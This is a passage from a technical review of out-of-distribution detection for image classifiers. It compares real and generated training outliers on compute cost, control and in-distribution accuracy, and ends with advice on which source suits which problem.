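Changes to training that take less compute can also produce gains of a similar size. On the full ImageNet benchmark, an ordinary classifier scored by MSP had a near-OOD AUROC of 76.0%. Combining ASH with AugMix, a method that trains on randomly altered copies of the known images, raised this to 82.2%. Anyone proposing a new generator should have to beat that combination as well as MSP.

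### Cost, control and accuracy

Outlier exposure needs only brief fine-tuning once a suitable dataset is available. Most of the work is in preparing the data. Zhang and colleagues started with 800 ImageNet classes to build their outliers for CIFAR, then used WordNet to remove 203 that were related to the known classes. They left outlier exposure out of their benchmark for a classifier of all thousand ImageNet classes because they couldn't find outliers that were clearly separate from the test data.

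*Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) gives the labour of collecting and cleaning data as the reason to generate outliers automatically. But generation often replaces human labour with computation. *ARES* (2025) notes that a GAN takes a lot of computation and careful work to train, and that the outliers are only as good as the GAN. Making outliers from feature vectors requires no image generator, but it can still take a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues had enough computing power to train VOS and NPOS on 200 ImageNet classes, but not on a thousand.

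Using generated outliers takes much less work if somebody has already produced them. A developer can download the 50,000 BigGAN images for CIFAR-100 as easily as a real dataset. If no usable generator exists for a new problem, training one from scratch makes sense only if collecting real outliers would be even harder.

Neither generated nor real outliers slow down the finished detector if it uses MSP or energy as its score. This is an advantage over methods such as nearest-neighbour detection, which has to store the features of the training images and search them for every new input. Zhang and colleagues found that the computation detectors needed at inference differed by orders of magnitude.

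Generating outliers gives more control over the training images and can produce scenes that a collection of unrelated web images can't supply. For example, *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) used Stable Diffusion to paint strange objects over known ones or onto empty stretches of road. A second model then marked the exact position of each object.

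Developers have less control over generated outliers than it appears, because a generator may not produce what they asked for. ARES adds that outliers made from the known data tend to stay close to it and may lack features of truly unfamiliar inputs. A varied real dataset contains many things its user never thought of, and this lack of control can be useful for detecting unexpected inputs.

Neither source of outliers has a clear advantage in accuracy on the known classes. In the OpenOOD tests, outlier exposure lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on both CIFAR datasets and by about 0.6 on ImageNet-200. VOS lowered it by 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and by at most 0.1 on the other two datasets. Botschen and colleagues' BigGAN outliers lowered it by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and did not lower it on CIFAR-100. Poor outliers can lower accuracy much more, as the GAN images did in Du and colleagues' tests.

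### Which source suits which problem

For everyday photographs, the evidence is stronger for real outliers than for generated ones, provided that a varied collection exists and someone has removed the known classes from it. The advantage is greatest for near-OOD inputs from sources similar to the outliers. For text classifiers, the published gains from real sentences are also large, and text is easy to collect.

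The evidence for generated outliers is strongest where web images have little in common with the task. In tests by Mirzaei and colleagues, RODEO's outliers worked far better than ImageNet photographs for medical images but slightly worse for manufactured items. Even for a specialised subject, then, the generator has to make outliers that resemble the actual faults or diseases.

A generator can also help when the only real outliers available have too little variety or are too unlike the in-distribution data. Mukhoti and colleagues' generated near-OOD images worked better as training outliers than images of house numbers or CIFAR-10 photographs, but the experiment didn't include a broad collection of web images.

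The case for using both together still rests mostly on the expectation that real images would supply variety and generated ones would fill the space close to the known classes. Hendrycks and colleagues showed that real outliers greatly improve a network already trained with a GAN, but they didn't show that generated outliers improve a network already trained with real ones.

OpenOOD's closest test of combining real and generated outliers is MixOE, which blends real outliers with known images. Its near-OOD score was 88.7% on CIFAR-10 and 81.0% on CIFAR-100, six to seven points below plain outlier exposure. Jingyang Zhang led both MixOE and the benchmark, so careless tuning by a rival can't explain the result. However, MixOE was designed for finer distinctions than those between CIFAR's classes, and blending is a cruder way than a good generator to produce images between the known ones and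 the real outliers. A developer who wants to combine the two sources can train one classifier with real outliers alone and another with both, and keep the generated outliers only if they improve near-OOD detection on images from a third source.
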